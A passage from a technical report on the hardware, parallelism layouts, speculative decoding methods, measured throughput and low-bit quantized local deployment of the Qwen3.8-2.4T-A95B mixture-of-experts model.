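
The pruned version also doesn't reduce the number of GPUs in vLLM's table, which is still eight B300s or 16 H200s. It frees about 300 GB for more or longer conversations, or 38 GB per GPU on an eight-GPU server. This would help most on B200s, where it could more than double the 25 GB per GPU that SGLang's developers found too little and might make a single server practical. A B300 server already has plenty of room, so there seems to be little reason to accept an unmeasured loss of quality on one.

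### AMD, Huawei and Alibaba chips

AMD supported the model from release day. It recommends the MXFP4 version on one server with eight MI355Xs. The older MI300X has no hardware for MXFP4, so AMD runs FP8 on two MI300X servers. Their 16 GPUs have 192 GB each, or about 3,070 GB in total, just above the 2,996 GB that vLLM's rule requires.

The released weights also run on Huawei's Ascend chips, which matters in China because US export controls restrict sales of the best Nvidia GPUs there. vLLM's guide for Ascend has two tested setups, each with 64 of Huawei's processors:

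| Servers | Processors | Weights | Maximum context in the test setup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 Atlas 800 A3 | 64 with 64 GB each | 8-bit, 2.33 TiB | 131,072 tokens |
| 8 Atlas 800 A2 | 64 with 64 GB each | 4-bit, 1.21 TiB | 262,144 tokens |

Both versions use 8-bit activations. The processor count is high mostly because each processor has little memory. By vLLM's 20 percent rule, the 8-bit version would need 49 processors, which rounds up to 64. The 4-bit version would need only 25, so 32 might be enough, but the developers used the extra memory for long contexts and the model's large intermediate results.

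On GPQA Diamond, the 8-bit version scored 93.75 percent and the 4-bit version 91.92 percent. This is the only one of these full-model tests on which the 4-bit version did clearly worse, but the gap is less than four questions. The developers give the scores "for reference only".

Alibaba has also run Qwen3.8 on its own chips, though the public evidence is for the hosted model. On 23 July, almost three weeks before the weights came out, it announced that its Zhenwu M890 "supernode" was serving Qwen3.8 to customers of Bailian, its model platform in China. A supernode connects many chips so closely that they can work as one large server. This one has 64 chips and 9 TB of memory, according to iFeng's *阿里云灵骏真武M890超节点成功适配Qwen3.8，上线百炼提供推理服务* (2026). That would be enough memory even for the BF16 version. The chips support formats from 32 bits down to 4, but Alibaba didn't say which one it used.

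Other companies can rent the same hardware. TechNode's *Alibaba Cloud Makes Its M890 AI Supernode Available in China* (2026) reports that the supernode had entered service on Alibaba's cloud by 12 August, starting in Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia. The downloaded model can probably run there, but the main vLLM and SGLang deployment guides for the model don't include the M890.

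## How serving software splits the model and how fast it runs

Serving software must divide the work of running Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B among the GPUs that hold it. A layout that gives one user very fast answers wastes much of the hardware when hundreds of people are waiting, so vLLM and SGLang both recommend different layouts for different loads.

### Three ways to divide the model

Tensor parallelism cuts the matrices in every layer into slices, one for each GPU. All the GPUs work on the same token at once, and each gets a partial result. They must add these results together, in an operation called an all-reduce, before any can continue. This normally happens twice per layer, after attention and after the experts, or 184 times for each pass through the 92 layers. The GPUs exchange only 8,192 numbers per token each time, about 16 KB, but every GPU has to wait for the slowest one.

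This layout is best for a single user. Writing one token takes little arithmetic, but the GPUs have to read all the active weights from memory. Eight GPUs that each read an eighth of the weights finish much sooner than one GPU that reads them all.

GPUs wait longer for each other when they are in different servers. AMD advises owners of two MI300X servers not to use tensor parallelism across all 16 GPUs, because the all-reduce between servers is very slow. The delay is shorter in Nvidia's GB300 racks because NVLink, a fast direct connection, joins 72 GPUs in 18 trays.

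Expert parallelism places whole experts on each GPU. With 16 GPUs, each holds 32 of the 512 experts in a layer. In every layer, the software sends a token's hidden state to the GPUs that hold its ten experts, then collects the results. The attention step usually uses data parallelism, where each GPU or small group of GPUs handles its own share of the users.

This works well with many users. Suppose 1,024 tokens from different conversations reach a layer together. Each expert gets 20 of them on average, and one GPU can process all 20 with the complete expert. Under tensor parallelism, all 16 GPUs would process the same 20 tokens, each with a thin slice of the expert, and GPUs are inefficient at small multiplications. With only one user, each token uses ten experts, so at least six of the 16 GPUs are idle. Popular experts can also overload the GPUs that hold them, so SGLang's team uses a load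 balancer.

Data parallelism for attention uses extra memory. If every GPU handled attention alone, each would need its own copy of about 40 billion attention parameters, or 80 GB at 16-bit precision. In the FP8 layout that vLLM recommends for heavy loads, each group of four GPUs shares one copy. The group size also matches the model's four key-value heads.

Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a run of consecutive layers. With eight GPUs, each computes 11 or 12 entire layers and passes the hidden state to the next. This takes seven transfers per token, totaling about 115 KB. Expert parallelism could require up to 30 MB per token, because every layer may send out as many as ten copies of the hidden state and get ten results back. AMD therefore uses pipeline parallelism between its two MI300X servers and tensor parallelism inside each one.

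A pipeline doesn't speed up writing a single answer. The model must finish each token before starting the next, so seven of the eight GPUs are idle at any moment. A pipeline can speed up processing a long prompt, because all the prompt's tokens are known in advance and the GPUs can work on different parts at once.

### Prefill and decode on separate machines

Serving software answers a prompt in two phases. In prefill, it processes the prompt thousands of tokens at a time, and the limit is usually how fast the GPUs can calculate. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time for each user, and the limit is more often how fast the GPUs can read memory and exchange results. If both phases share GPUs, a long new prompt can delay the next token for other users.

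With separate groups of GPUs, each phase can have its own layout. For prefill, SGLang's team uses a pipeline and cuts each prompt into chunks. The first GPU works on the second chunk while the second GPU works on the first chunk. A single prompt of eight chunks takes 15 rounds to pass through eight GPUs, and each GPU is idle for seven of them. If more prompts follow immediately, their chunks fill the gaps.

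LMSYS, the organization that publishes the SGLang team's posts, compared this layout with expert parallelism on prompts of 8,192 tokens:

| Format and GPUs | Pipeline, input tokens/s per GPU | Expert parallelism, input tokens/s per GPU | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FP8, 16 GPUs | 5,231 | 3,421 | 1.53× |
| NVFP4, 8 GPUs | 8,363 | 5,151 | 1.62× |

The pipeline has no expert traffic to wait for, and the software can run most of the transfers between stages while the next chunk is being computed. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports a similar result for Moonshot's model, with 91 percent of the transfer time overlapping with computation. A pipeline reached about 1.7 times the best prefill speed of a layout that combined tensor and expert parallelism, and was slower only when the server had a single request.

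The prefill GPUs then have to send the data they computed to the decode GPUs. For an 8,192-token prompt in Qwen's model, they send about 0.39 GB of KV cache in FP8 and 0.29 GB of DeltaNet state in 16 bits, plus some smaller items. vLLM (2026) describes transferring these two kinds of data correctly as one of two main challenges in serving the earlier Qwen3.5 this way.

The prefill and decode GPUs also divide the data differently. SGLang uses a staging buffer, an area of memory where the prefill GPUs put each finished chunk. The decode GPUs collect the chunks and rearrange them to fit their own layout while the prefill GPUs process the rest of the prompt. An operator can therefore change the number of prefill GPUs without changing the decode layout.

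Separation doesn't always increase throughput. In its tests of the smaller Qwen3.5-122B, NVIDIA got 1,173 output tokens a second per B200 GPU from a combined setup and only 917 from a separate one, at the same speed per user. On H200s, the figures were 720 and 257. Prefix caching covered 90 percent of each prompt, so the prefill GPUs had little work but still counted in the per-GPU average. The separate setups also had a software setting that slowed them by about 7 percent, and on H200s they lacked the speculative decoding that the combined setup had. Even so, the result is relevant to agents, whose prompts are often mostly cached.

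NVIDIA publishes setups for serving Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B with Dynamo, its software for coordinating groups of servers. Running prefill and decode together takes 16 GPUs, while running them on separate GPUs takes 32 GB300s or 48 GB200s. The separate setups use 16-way tensor parallelism for both phases, so they don't benefit from SGLang's prefill pipeline.

### Guessing several tokens ahead

During decode for one user, the GPUs read tens of billions of weights to produce each token. Checking a few more tokens in the same pass takes only a little longer, so speculative decoding uses a small model to guess the next tokens for the large model to check.

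Qwen included such a model in the download, an extra layer called the multi-token prediction (MTP) head. With three guesses, a cycle works like this:

1. The full model has just produced a token. The head uses that token and the full model's last hidden state to guess the next one.
2. The head repeats this with its own guess as the newest token, until it has three guesses.
3. The full model processes the latest confirmed token and the three guesses in one pass, which gives its own probabilities for every position.
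4. The software checks the guesses from left to right. At the first rejection, it throws away that guess and all later ones.
5. The full model supplies one more token, either a replacement for the rejected guess or a bonus token if all three guesses passed.

Each cycle therefore produces between one and four tokens. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the acceptance rule. The software always accepts a guessed token if the full model assigns it at least as high a probability as the head did. Otherwise, the chance of acceptance is the full model's probability divided by the head's. For example, if the head assigned a token 0.8 and the full model assigns it 0.6, the chance is 75 percent. If the software chooses replacements for rejected tokens correctly, the output follows exactly the same probabilities as ordinary decoding, so guessing doesn't make the answers worse.

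The average time per token is:

L = (T_draft + T_verify) / τ

T_draft is the time the head takes to guess, T_verify is the time the full model takes to check, and τ (tau) is the average number of tokens produced per cycle.

### Why three guesses worked better than one

vLLM's developers first measured one guess per cycle and found that it wasn't worth using. The full model accepted 64.8 percent of the guesses, so τ was about 1.65, but a single user's speed rose by only 3.4 percent. The cycles must have taken almost 1.6 times as long as ordinary steps. With 128 simultaneous requests, performance fell by 9 percent, and with 256 it fell by 23 percent. The GPUs were then busy enough that guessing and checking took time away from other users' tokens.

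Guessing three tokens per cycle raised a single user's speed from 133 to 304 tokens a second in NVFP4 and from 130 to 307 in FP8. This is partly because each cycle has some overhead that doesn't depend on the number of guesses, and accepting more tokens per cycle reduces the overhead per token.

The number of guesses can't explain the whole difference, though. If the model had accepted 64.8 percent at every position, three guesses would have given 1 + 0.648 + 0.420 + 0.272 = 2.34 tokens per cycle. Even if the extra work took no time, the speed would have risen by a factor of only 2.34, but the FP8 speed rose by a factor of 2.36. The acceptance rate was almost certainly higher in the three-guess test, perhaps because the text was easier to predict. Cheng and colleagues note that models accept more guesses in code than in open-ended chat, so the gain will probably vary among users.

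On a busy server, guessing mainly speeds up individual answers. In a matched comparison by LMSYS, guessing made each user's output 2.33 times as fast but raised total throughput by only 10 percent. SGLang's FP8 setup for the heaviest loads turns it off.

Speculative decoding is also hard to combine with a pipeline. The MTP head needs both the table that turns tokens into numbers, which is on the first GPU, and the table that scores candidate tokens, which is on the last. LMSYS solved this for separate prefill machines by putting a second copy of the first table on the last GPU. SGLang still can't use a pipeline with speculative decoding when prefill and decoding share the same GPUs, so its H200 and MI300X recipes leave speculative decoding out.

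### Undoing a wrong guess

Wrong guesses are easy to remove from an ordinary attention layer, because the server ignores the KV cache entries after the last accepted token. In a DeltaNet layer, they cause the same problem as prefix caching does, because the guesses have already overwritten the state and the server can't recover the earlier one.

The simple solution is to save a copy of the state after every token in the check. SGLang used to do this, according to PyTorch, with a separate memory slot for each guessed token. For Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, one copy takes 0.58 GB at 32-bit precision, so a check of four tokens needs 2.3 GB per request. That is a lot on a server where the DeltaNet state already limits the number of users. Hyperstack, a GPU rental company, ran the model on several servers and also found that the state, not the KV cache, set the limit.

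ReplaySSM stores the inputs to the state instead of copies of it. SGLang uses it as follows:

1. The server keeps the state after the last confirmed token and doesn't change it during the check.
2. For every token in the check, it records the key, the value and the two numbers that control forgetting and writing.
3. Once it knows which guesses the full model accepted, it applies the recorded inputs of the accepted tokens to the saved state, in order.
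4. It discards the other inputs, which never affected the saved state.

A copy of the state takes 64 KB for each head and layer, but a token's inputs take only a few hundred bytes. Checking four tokens needs about 20 MB per request instead of 2.3 GB. The rebuilt state is bit-for-bit identical to what ordinary decoding would have produced, as long as the replay repeats the same arithmetic. An early version for Kimi K3 recalculated the forgetting factor with a slightly different formula, and LMSYS found that the state drifted from the correct values while the output still looked right.

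The method comes from researchers at Princeton and Nvidia. *Snakes and Ladders*, a 2024 paper, had already proposed a similar technique called Activation Replay. Liou, Nover and colleagues (2026), in *ReplaySSM*, went further and stopped updating the stored state after every step. They wrote the DeltaNet rule in a different form:

uₜ = βₜ (vₜ − αₜ Sₜ₋₁ kₜ)

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ + uₜ kₜᵀ

Here uₜ is the correction that token t makes to the value stored under its key, and the other symbols are defined as in the DeltaNet rule above. After h more tokens, the state is the old state, shrunk h times, plus the h corrections, each shrunk once for every later token. The server can therefore leave the large state unchanged and keep a short list of keys and corrections, combining the two when it needs an output. It updates the stored state only when the list is full, which in their tests was after 16 tokens.

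This saves time as well as memory, because the server no longer has to write the state back at every step. With 256 simultaneous requests, Liou and colleagues made ordinary decoding 1.20 to 1.47 times as fast on four models with fixed-size states. On the two larger models, including Qwen3.5-122B, throughput was about 1.8 times that of vLLM's existing speculative decoding. An earlier post, also called *ReplaySSM*, reports that the method allowed 3.0 to 3.3 times as many simultaneous requests in the same memory.

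Neither publication tested Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, but it should benefit too because it has the same kind of layers as Qwen3.5. The gains the researchers reported don't necessarily apply to SGLang, which updates the state after every check. For Kimi K3, LMSYS reports room for more users but no faster steps. SGLang operators have to turn on ReplaySSM themselves.

### DSpark, a separate guessing model

The MTP head makes its guesses one after another, so more guesses take more time. DSpark, which Cheng and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University published in July, calculates them nearly all at once. Guessing every position independently can produce nonsense, such as "of problem" when both "of course" and "no problem" would fit, so DSpark adds a very small step that adjusts each guess to the one before it.

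It also estimates how likely each guess is to pass and, when the server is busy, drops the doubtful ones before the full model checks them. Most guesses can fail in ordinary conversation. In LMSYS's chat test with Kimi K3, a cycle produced about 2.7 tokens from eight checked positions. Dropping doubtful guesses raised throughput by 68 percent with 256 simultaneous requests but made little difference with eight or fewer.

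In DeepSeek's own service, V4-Flash generated each user's output 60 to 85 percent faster with DSpark than with one guess from an MTP head, at the same total throughput. Judging by vLLM's result, one guess is a weak baseline. SGLang's developers trained a DSpark model for Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. With one user, it produced 378 tokens a second, 9 percent more than the MTP head's 346. DSpark averaged 4 tokens per cycle instead of 3.3, but each cycle took about 11 percent longer.

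DSpark needs memory for its own weights and cache, so SGLang's tested B300 setup reduces the maximum context to 200,000 tokens. DSpark also doesn't work with pipelines or with SGLang's expert-parallel layouts for heavy loads. *ForeSpark* (2026), published in November, builds on DFlash2. DFlash2 gets a similar number of accepted tokens to DSpark and replaces its extra step with a lightweight choice among the top candidates.

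### Speed for one user

These are the main results for a single user, in output tokens a second:

| Measured by | Format and GPUs | No guessing | MTP head | DSpark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| vLLM | FP8, 16 GPUs | 130 | 307 | – |
| vLLM | NVFP4, 8 GPUs | 133 | 304 | – |
| LMSYS | NVFP4, 8 B300s | – | 346 | 378 |

LMSYS also reached 362 in FP8 on 16 GB300s, and NVIDIA reports over 350 in FP8 on the same type of GPU. The formats give similar speeds here, but NVFP4 needs half as many GPUs.

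At 133 tokens a second, each token takes 7.5 milliseconds. Eight B300s, each reading about 8 TB a second, should need only about 2 milliseconds to read the active weights in Inferact's NVFP4 version. Most of the remaining time probably goes to all-reduces and the overhead of starting many small calculations. When SGLang's developers worked on this overhead for Kimi K3, its speed for one user rose from 44 to 113 tokens a second without any guessing, and faster communication between GPUs contributed more than any other change.

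The LMSYS results with guessing depend on how predictable the text is. Averaging 3.3 tokens per cycle with three guesses requires an acceptance rate of about 87 percent at each position. At the 64.8 percent that vLLM measured for one guess, SGLang's speed would drop from 346 tokens a second to about 245.

### More users, slower answers

vLLM's developers also tested the NVFP4 version with up to 128 simultaneous requests on eight GB300s. They used plain tensor parallelism and apparently no guessing. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The last column shows how long a user would wait for 1,024 tokens of output, not counting prefill:

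| Simultaneous requests | Output tokens/s per user | Total tokens/s per GPU | Time to write 1,024 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 101 | 108 | 10 seconds |
| 32 | 41.9 | 1,338 | 24 seconds |
| 64 | 26.9 | 1,715 | 38 seconds |
| 128 | 18.3 | 2,170 | 56 seconds |

As simultaneous requests rose from one to 128, total throughput rose by a factor of 20 while each user's speed fell by a factor of 5.5. Users share each read of the weights, so serving the first additional ones takes little extra time. The benefit then shrinks, and going from 64 requests to 128 raised total throughput by 27 percent but cut each user's speed by 32 percent.

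The slowdown matters more for this model than for most because it always reasons before answering. At 18.3 tokens a second, a user would wait about 18 minutes for it to finish 20,000 tokens of reasoning, compared with about one minute at 304 tokens a second.

Expert parallelism does much better at high loads. vLLM reports up to 4,300 total tokens a second per GPU in NVFP4 with 16 GPUs and faster communication software, almost twice the best result in the table. These are the highest published figures:

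| Measured by | Format | GPUs | Total tokens/s per GPU | Output tokens/s per user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| vLLM | FP8 | 16 | up to 3,200 | not given |
| LMSYS | FP8 | 48 | 3,532 | 30 |
| NVIDIA | FP8 | not given | "over 4K" | not given |
| vLLM | NVFP4 | 16 | up to 4,300 | not given |
| LMSYS | NVFP4 | 20 active, 24 allocated | 5,126 | 36 |

"Total" includes prompt tokens. LMSYS used 8,192 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens, so only a ninth of its total is new text. The 5,126 tokens a second per GPU therefore include about 570 output tokens.

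LMSYS also leaves four idle GPUs out of this average. Each of its two prefill pipelines used six GPUs, but GB300 trays hold four, so each pipeline occupied two trays and left two GPUs idle. Averaged over all 24 GPUs, throughput is about 4,270 tokens a second per GPU, roughly the same as vLLM's best result. SGLang's lead in NVFP4 therefore depends on whether the operator can use the idle GPUs for something else.

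In its tests with separate prefill and decode, LMSYS forced an average of 3.3 tokens per cycle instead of letting the model accept or reject real guesses. This makes layouts easier to compare, but real text may give a lower average. A lower average would probably reduce the 5,126 figure modestly, since guessing added only 10 percent to throughput in LMSYS's matched comparison. It would reduce the 36 tokens a second per user much more.

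NVIDIA's "over 4K" is well above the FP8 results from vLLM and LMSYS, but it is harder to judge because NVIDIA gives no prompt length, answer length or number of users. Longer prompts or shorter answers would raise the total because prefill handles tokens much faster than decode. NVIDIA may also have had better software. The other two FP8 figures are safer for planning.

All of these figures come from developers of the serving software or from the company that sells the GPUs, and Nvidia's engineers worked on both vLLM's and SGLang's versions. The test load is unlike much agent work. When Artificial Analysis ran its index on the September snapshot of Qwen3.8-Max, the model processed about 97 input tokens for every output token, compared with eight in LMSYS's test. Nvidia's Dynamo recipes include a somewhat more realistic test, in which the server can reuse 70 percent of the prompt from its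 cache, but they don't give results for it.

AMD published speeds only as part of its accuracy tests. On the short math problems of GSM8K, eight MI355Xs generated a total of 1,060 tokens a second in MXFP4, and 16 MI300Xs generated 113 in FP8. Neither run was a tuned speed test, and the prompts were too short for a fair comparison with Nvidia's figures. Still, the gap between the two AMD systems is large enough to concern anyone planning to use MI300Xs.

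### Measurements by hosts and outside testers

Vultr, a cloud company, tested the model with vLLM on two servers with eight B200s each and up to 512 simultaneous requests. The scale of its chart ends at 23,000 total tokens a second, or about 1,440 per GPU, a third of vLLM's best figure. Vultr rents out these servers, so it has no reason to make them look slow. B200s have less memory than GB300s, and the connection between two separate servers is slower than the connection between trays in one rack. An operator with hardware like Vultr's should expect speeds closer to Vultr's result than to vLLM's.

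The closest independent benchmark, SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Qwen3.5*, tested an earlier model with the same mix of about 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens and required 50 output tokens a second per user. B300s reached 15,815 total tokens a second per GPU, B200s 12,503 and MI355Xs 6,209, all in 4-bit formats with SGLang. If SemiAnalysis used the largest Qwen3.5 model, which has 17 billion active parameters, scaling the B300 result to 95 billion active parameters gives about 2,800 tokens a second per GPU. The published figures for Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B are higher but look plausible, because LMSYS's best result allowed slower answers. SemiAnalysis doesn't appear to have published the same test for that model.

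Artificial Analysis measured the average wait for the first word of the answer on commercial services running the released weights. It was 25.9 seconds on Modal, 26.2 seconds on Fireworks and 60.4 seconds on DigitalOcean, according to *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. On Alibaba's own API, it was 121 seconds, as mentioned earlier. These times include the reasoning before the answer, so they depend on how much the model wrote as well as how fast it wrote. All four companies serve the same model, so the nearly fivefold gap between the fastest and slowest probably has more to do with their hardware, software and load than with the model.

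## Running the model on a workstation or a single ordinary server

Even the 4-bit versions for servers need eight large GPUs. Unsloth, a company that makes software for running and training open-weight models, released much smaller files on launch day. The smallest is 397 GB, which fits in the memory of a very large workstation.

### Files for llama.cpp

Unsloth's files use GGUF, the format of llama.cpp, an open-source program that runs language models on ordinary computers, with or without a GPU. Unsloth's Qwen3.8 guide lists these sizes:

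| File | Size | Average bits per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1-bit, smallest | 397 GB | 1.3 |
| 1-bit, standard | 508 GB | 1.7 |
| 2-bit | 657 GB | 2.1 |
| 8-bit | 2.6 TB | 8.5 |
| BF16 | 4.9 TB | 16 |

The averages assume 2.446 trillion parameters, the count that matches the full-size files. Unsloth reportedly also made files of about 956 GB and 1.31 TB, which would average 3.1 and 4.3 bits per parameter, but the guide doesn't list them.

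The 4-bit formats round each weight separately, while the 1-bit formats round eight weights together. In the 1-bit formats, each weight becomes roughly −1, 0 or 1 times a scale factor, so eight weights can form 3⁸ = 6,561 patterns. The standard format stores the position of the closest match in a list of 2,048 of these patterns, which takes 11 bits. Unsloth shortened the list to 256 patterns, which reduces the position to 8 bits but often makes the closest match less accurate. Including the scale factors, the standard format uses 1.5625 bits per weight and the smallest uses 1.1875. The smallest file runs only in Unsloth's modified copy of llama.cpp.

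### More bits for the layers that every token uses

Unsloth calls its method "dynamic" because it chooses a format for each layer separately. It runs sample texts through the model to find the weights that matter most, and gives the layers containing them more bits (Unsloth). The Hugging Face page *Qwen3.8 27B lean 4bit mlx*, for a Mac version of the smaller model, describes the allocation in one of Unsloth's "3-bit" files. Only two of the large matrices in each layer have 3 bits per weight. The attention value matrices and the output table have 5, and everything else has 4. The Mac version failed several tests with other 3-bit schemes and passed them all with this allocation.

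The sizes of the two 1-bit files show the allocation for the large model. The standard format uses 0.375 bits more per weight, and its file is 111 GB larger, so Unsloth must have used these formats for about 2.37 trillion weights, almost exactly the number in the routed experts. Everything else takes up about 45 GB in both files, or roughly 7 bits for each of the other 49 billion parameters. The average is lower if the files include the MTP layer.

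This is a sensible way to spend the bits, because errors outside the routed experts affect every token.

### Sharing the weights between a GPU and ordinary memory

llama.cpp can keep part of a model in GPU memory and the rest in ordinary memory, where the main processor does the calculations. With a mixture of experts, the best split is usually to put the routed experts in ordinary memory and everything else on the GPU. Bartlett (2026), in *GTX 1650 vs RTX 3060 on a 35B MoE*, ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B this way on an old graphics card with only 4 GB of memory. With 38 of the 40 expert layers in ordinary memory, the model wrote 20 tokens a second.

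llama.cpp's default split can leave most of a GPU's memory unused. In Bartlett's *Nineteen gigabytes of my 3090 sat empty. The 3060 kept up*, it put 5.4 GB of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a 24 GB card. Changing one setting filled the card and raised the speed by 34 to 40 percent.

Unsloth's rule of thumb is that GPU memory and system RAM should add up to at least the file size. For the 397 GB file, it recommends 450 GB or more. The extra 53 GB is enough for the operating system and the KV cache, which takes about 25 GB in 16 bits for a conversation at the native context length. An older server with eight 80 GB GPUs can hold the 508 GB file entirely in GPU memory.

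### The memory-bandwidth limit

The time needed to read the active weights from memory sets an upper limit on speed for one user without speculative decoding:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ data read per token

At an average of 1.3 bits each, 95 billion active parameters take up about 16 GB. A machine that reads 500 GB a second could then generate at most about 30 tokens a second.

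The limit is lower because the active parameters are stored with more bits each than the average parameter. A token's routed experts take up only about 7 GB in the smallest file, but the other layers add about 43 GB. The computer has to read around 50 GB per token, so at 500 GB a second it can generate at most about 10 tokens a second. Apple's M3 Ultra chip reads 819 GB a second, according to Willison, so a Mac Studio with that chip could reach about 16 tokens a second.

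A GPU speeds up generation even when it holds only a small part of the model. Suppose the 500 GB/s machine also has a workstation card with 96 GB of memory that reads 1,800 GB a second. For each token, the card reads its 43 GB in 24 milliseconds, and reading the experts from ordinary memory takes another 14 milliseconds. The limit rises from 10 tokens a second to about 26, although the card holds only a ninth of the model.

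The 2-bit file needs 260 GB more memory than the smallest one but is only slightly slower, because the data read per token rises only from about 50 GB to 56 GB. Anyone with enough memory for it has little reason to choose a 1-bit file.

### Speeds on real machines

No named user appears to have published speeds for running Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B on a Mac Studio cluster, on a large-memory server or from disk. Some people may well have tried, since the GGUF repository had about 18,000 downloads in August (Unsloth's Qwen3.8 collection).

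Unsloth reports about 20 tokens a second for one user on Nvidia B200s, and over 120 in total with several users. Each B200 reads about 8,000 GB a second, so even if only one GPU read at a time, the limit for one user would be around 160 tokens a second. The model has the same overhead as on the larger servers, and unpacking the 1-bit patterns takes extra computation. Long conversations are slower still, because at the native context limit the KV cache adds about 25 GB to the 50 GB of weights that the computer reads for each token.

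Tests of other models give a rough idea of what to expect from cheaper machines. Most of these models had about 4 bits per weight, and the active parameters in Unsloth's smallest file also average a little over 4 bits. The last column therefore simply adjusts each speed for the number of active parameters:

| Hardware | Model tested | Tokens/s | Rough equivalent for Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
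| Mac Studio, M3 Ultra, 512 GB | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 40.1 (short context), 22.2 (64,000 tokens) | 7, falling to 4 |
| Large-memory server with a GPU | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 22.5 | 4 |
| Mac Studio cluster | Kimi K2 | 25 | 8 |

The single-Mac result comes from oMLX's *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B*, a page of user-submitted benchmarks. It is probably the best guide because the two Qwen models share an architecture. The short-context speed was a little over 40 percent of the bandwidth limit. The server result is the average of 28 runs in *Qwen3.5-397B IQ4_NL Measured*.

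A cluster of machines can run the larger files. Geerling (2025), in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, tested a stack of Macs lent by Apple that had 1.5 TB of memory and cost just under $40,000. That would be enough memory for a 4-bit version of Qwen's model. Speed depends heavily on how the Macs are connected. Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* reports that Kimi K2 ran at 25 tokens a second when the Macs could read each other's memory directly and at 5 over an ordinary connection.

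Speculative decoding could speed up generation on all these machines. Checking four tokens in one pass requires reading at most four sets of routed experts, or 28 GB, while the other 43 GB is read only once. At the 2.3 to 3.3 tokens per cycle from the server tests, the speed limit set by memory bandwidth would rise by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3, though the extra computation would offset some of that gain.

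### Running from disk

If the experts don't all fit in memory, the speed depends mainly on the SSD. An SSD that reads 7 GB a second would take about one second to fetch one token's experts from the smallest file. If half of the needed experts were already in memory, the speed would be closer to two tokens a second. The computer would still need about 45 GB of memory for the other layers, and more for the conversation.

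Streaming weights from an SSD works better for smaller models. Willison (2026) describes flash-moe, a program that streams 2-bit experts from an SSD and keeps only 5.5 GB of other weights in memory. Bartlett's 32 GB computer ran Qwen3.8-Flash-Next at 8.7 tokens a second while reading 25 MiB from the SSD for each token. With no experts in memory, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B would need to read about 260 times as much data per token.

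### Waiting for the reasoning to finish

Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B always reasons before it answers, so the user has to wait for the answer to begin. Without that wait, seven tokens a second might be fine, since it is about as fast as many people read. The waiting times below are based on the speeds from the SSD estimate, the Mac Studio estimate and Unsloth's B200 result.

| Reasoning and answer | 1 token/s | 7 tokens/s | 20 tokens/s |
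| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8,000 tokens | 2.2 hours | 19 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 52,740 tokens | 15 hours | 2.1 hours | 44 minutes |
| 128,000 tokens | 36 hours | 5.1 hours | 1.8 hours |

The first two lengths come from tests in which Qwen3.8-27B used about 8,000 reasoning tokens on a typical hard science question and 52,740 tokens for one very long answer. The third is the output limit in vLLM's sample request, which asks only for three prime numbers above 100. The model shouldn't need nearly that many tokens, but the limit shows how much room the developers recommend leaving. Setting the reasoning effort to low should shorten the wait considerably.

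Long prompts add to the delay. The 512 GB Mac Studio took 16 seconds to process an 8,192-token prompt with Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 5.6 times as many active parameters, so the same prompt would probably take about a minute and a half. A 64,000-token prompt, which is common in agent work, would take around 17 minutes. A user could leave a hard problem running overnight, but conversation and interactive coding would be painfully slow.

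### Quality at one to three bits

Nobody appears to have published a measured quality loss for Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B at 1, 2 or 3 bits. Dudeman2512's measurements of rounding error stop at 4 bits. Unsloth's guide says that benchmarks of the new 1-bit formats are still running, and gives these results for an unnamed large model instead:

| Format | Bits per weight | Same top token as the original | KL divergence |
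| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IQ1_S (standard) | 1.5625 | 78.9% | 0.56 |
| UD-IQ1_XS | 1.4375 | 75.7% | 0.69 |
| UD-IQ1_XXS | 1.3125 | 71.3% | 0.88 |
| UD-IQ1_XXXS (smallest) | 1.1875 | 66.3% | 1.11 |

The model is almost certainly Kimi K3, because Unsloth reports the same 78.9 percent for its 1-bit version of K3 elsewhere. KL divergence measures how far the compressed model's probabilities are from the original's:

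D = Σ p(t) × log(p(t) / q(t))

Here p(t) is the original model's probability for token t, q(t) is the compressed model's, and the sum covers every possible next token. Identical models score zero. Unsloth's 4-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B scored between 0.01 and 0.06, depending on the type of text.

Unsloth describes the 1-bit results as good, but the smallest format chose a different top token a third of the time. Some of those differences would be harmless, but a long chain of reasoning contains thousands of tokens, and a real mistake could occur at any of them.

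Tests of the 27B model show that a compressed version can often pick the same top token as the original and still fail at solving problems. *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, for which Migdał spent about $3,000 on rented GPUs, found that the 4-bit version matched the original on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The 2-bit version scored noticeably lower and wrote about a quarter more tokens on the tasks that both solved. At 1 bit, the model did no better than random guessing on GPQA Diamond, and more reasoning made it worse because it often ran out of tokens before answering. Yet Unsloth had measured about 72 percent top-token agreement for the smallest 1-bit file of the 27B model, more than for its smallest version of the large model. The percentages come from different models and probably different texts, so they aren't strictly comparable.

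Unsloth advises against using 1-bit versions of the 27B model for agents or tools because they get stuck in loops and return empty answers. Larger models can work better at 1-bit. In November, Unsloth reported 69.5 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 for a 1-bit version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 68.3 percent for one of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The Flash-Next file is a weak comparison because it averages about 3.4 bits per parameter despite its 1-bit label. Both versions also used a newer method that Unsloth doesn't list for Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The 397 GB file may be quite capable, but it should be tested before anyone relies on it for serious work.

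### Qwen3.8-27B on one ordinary computer

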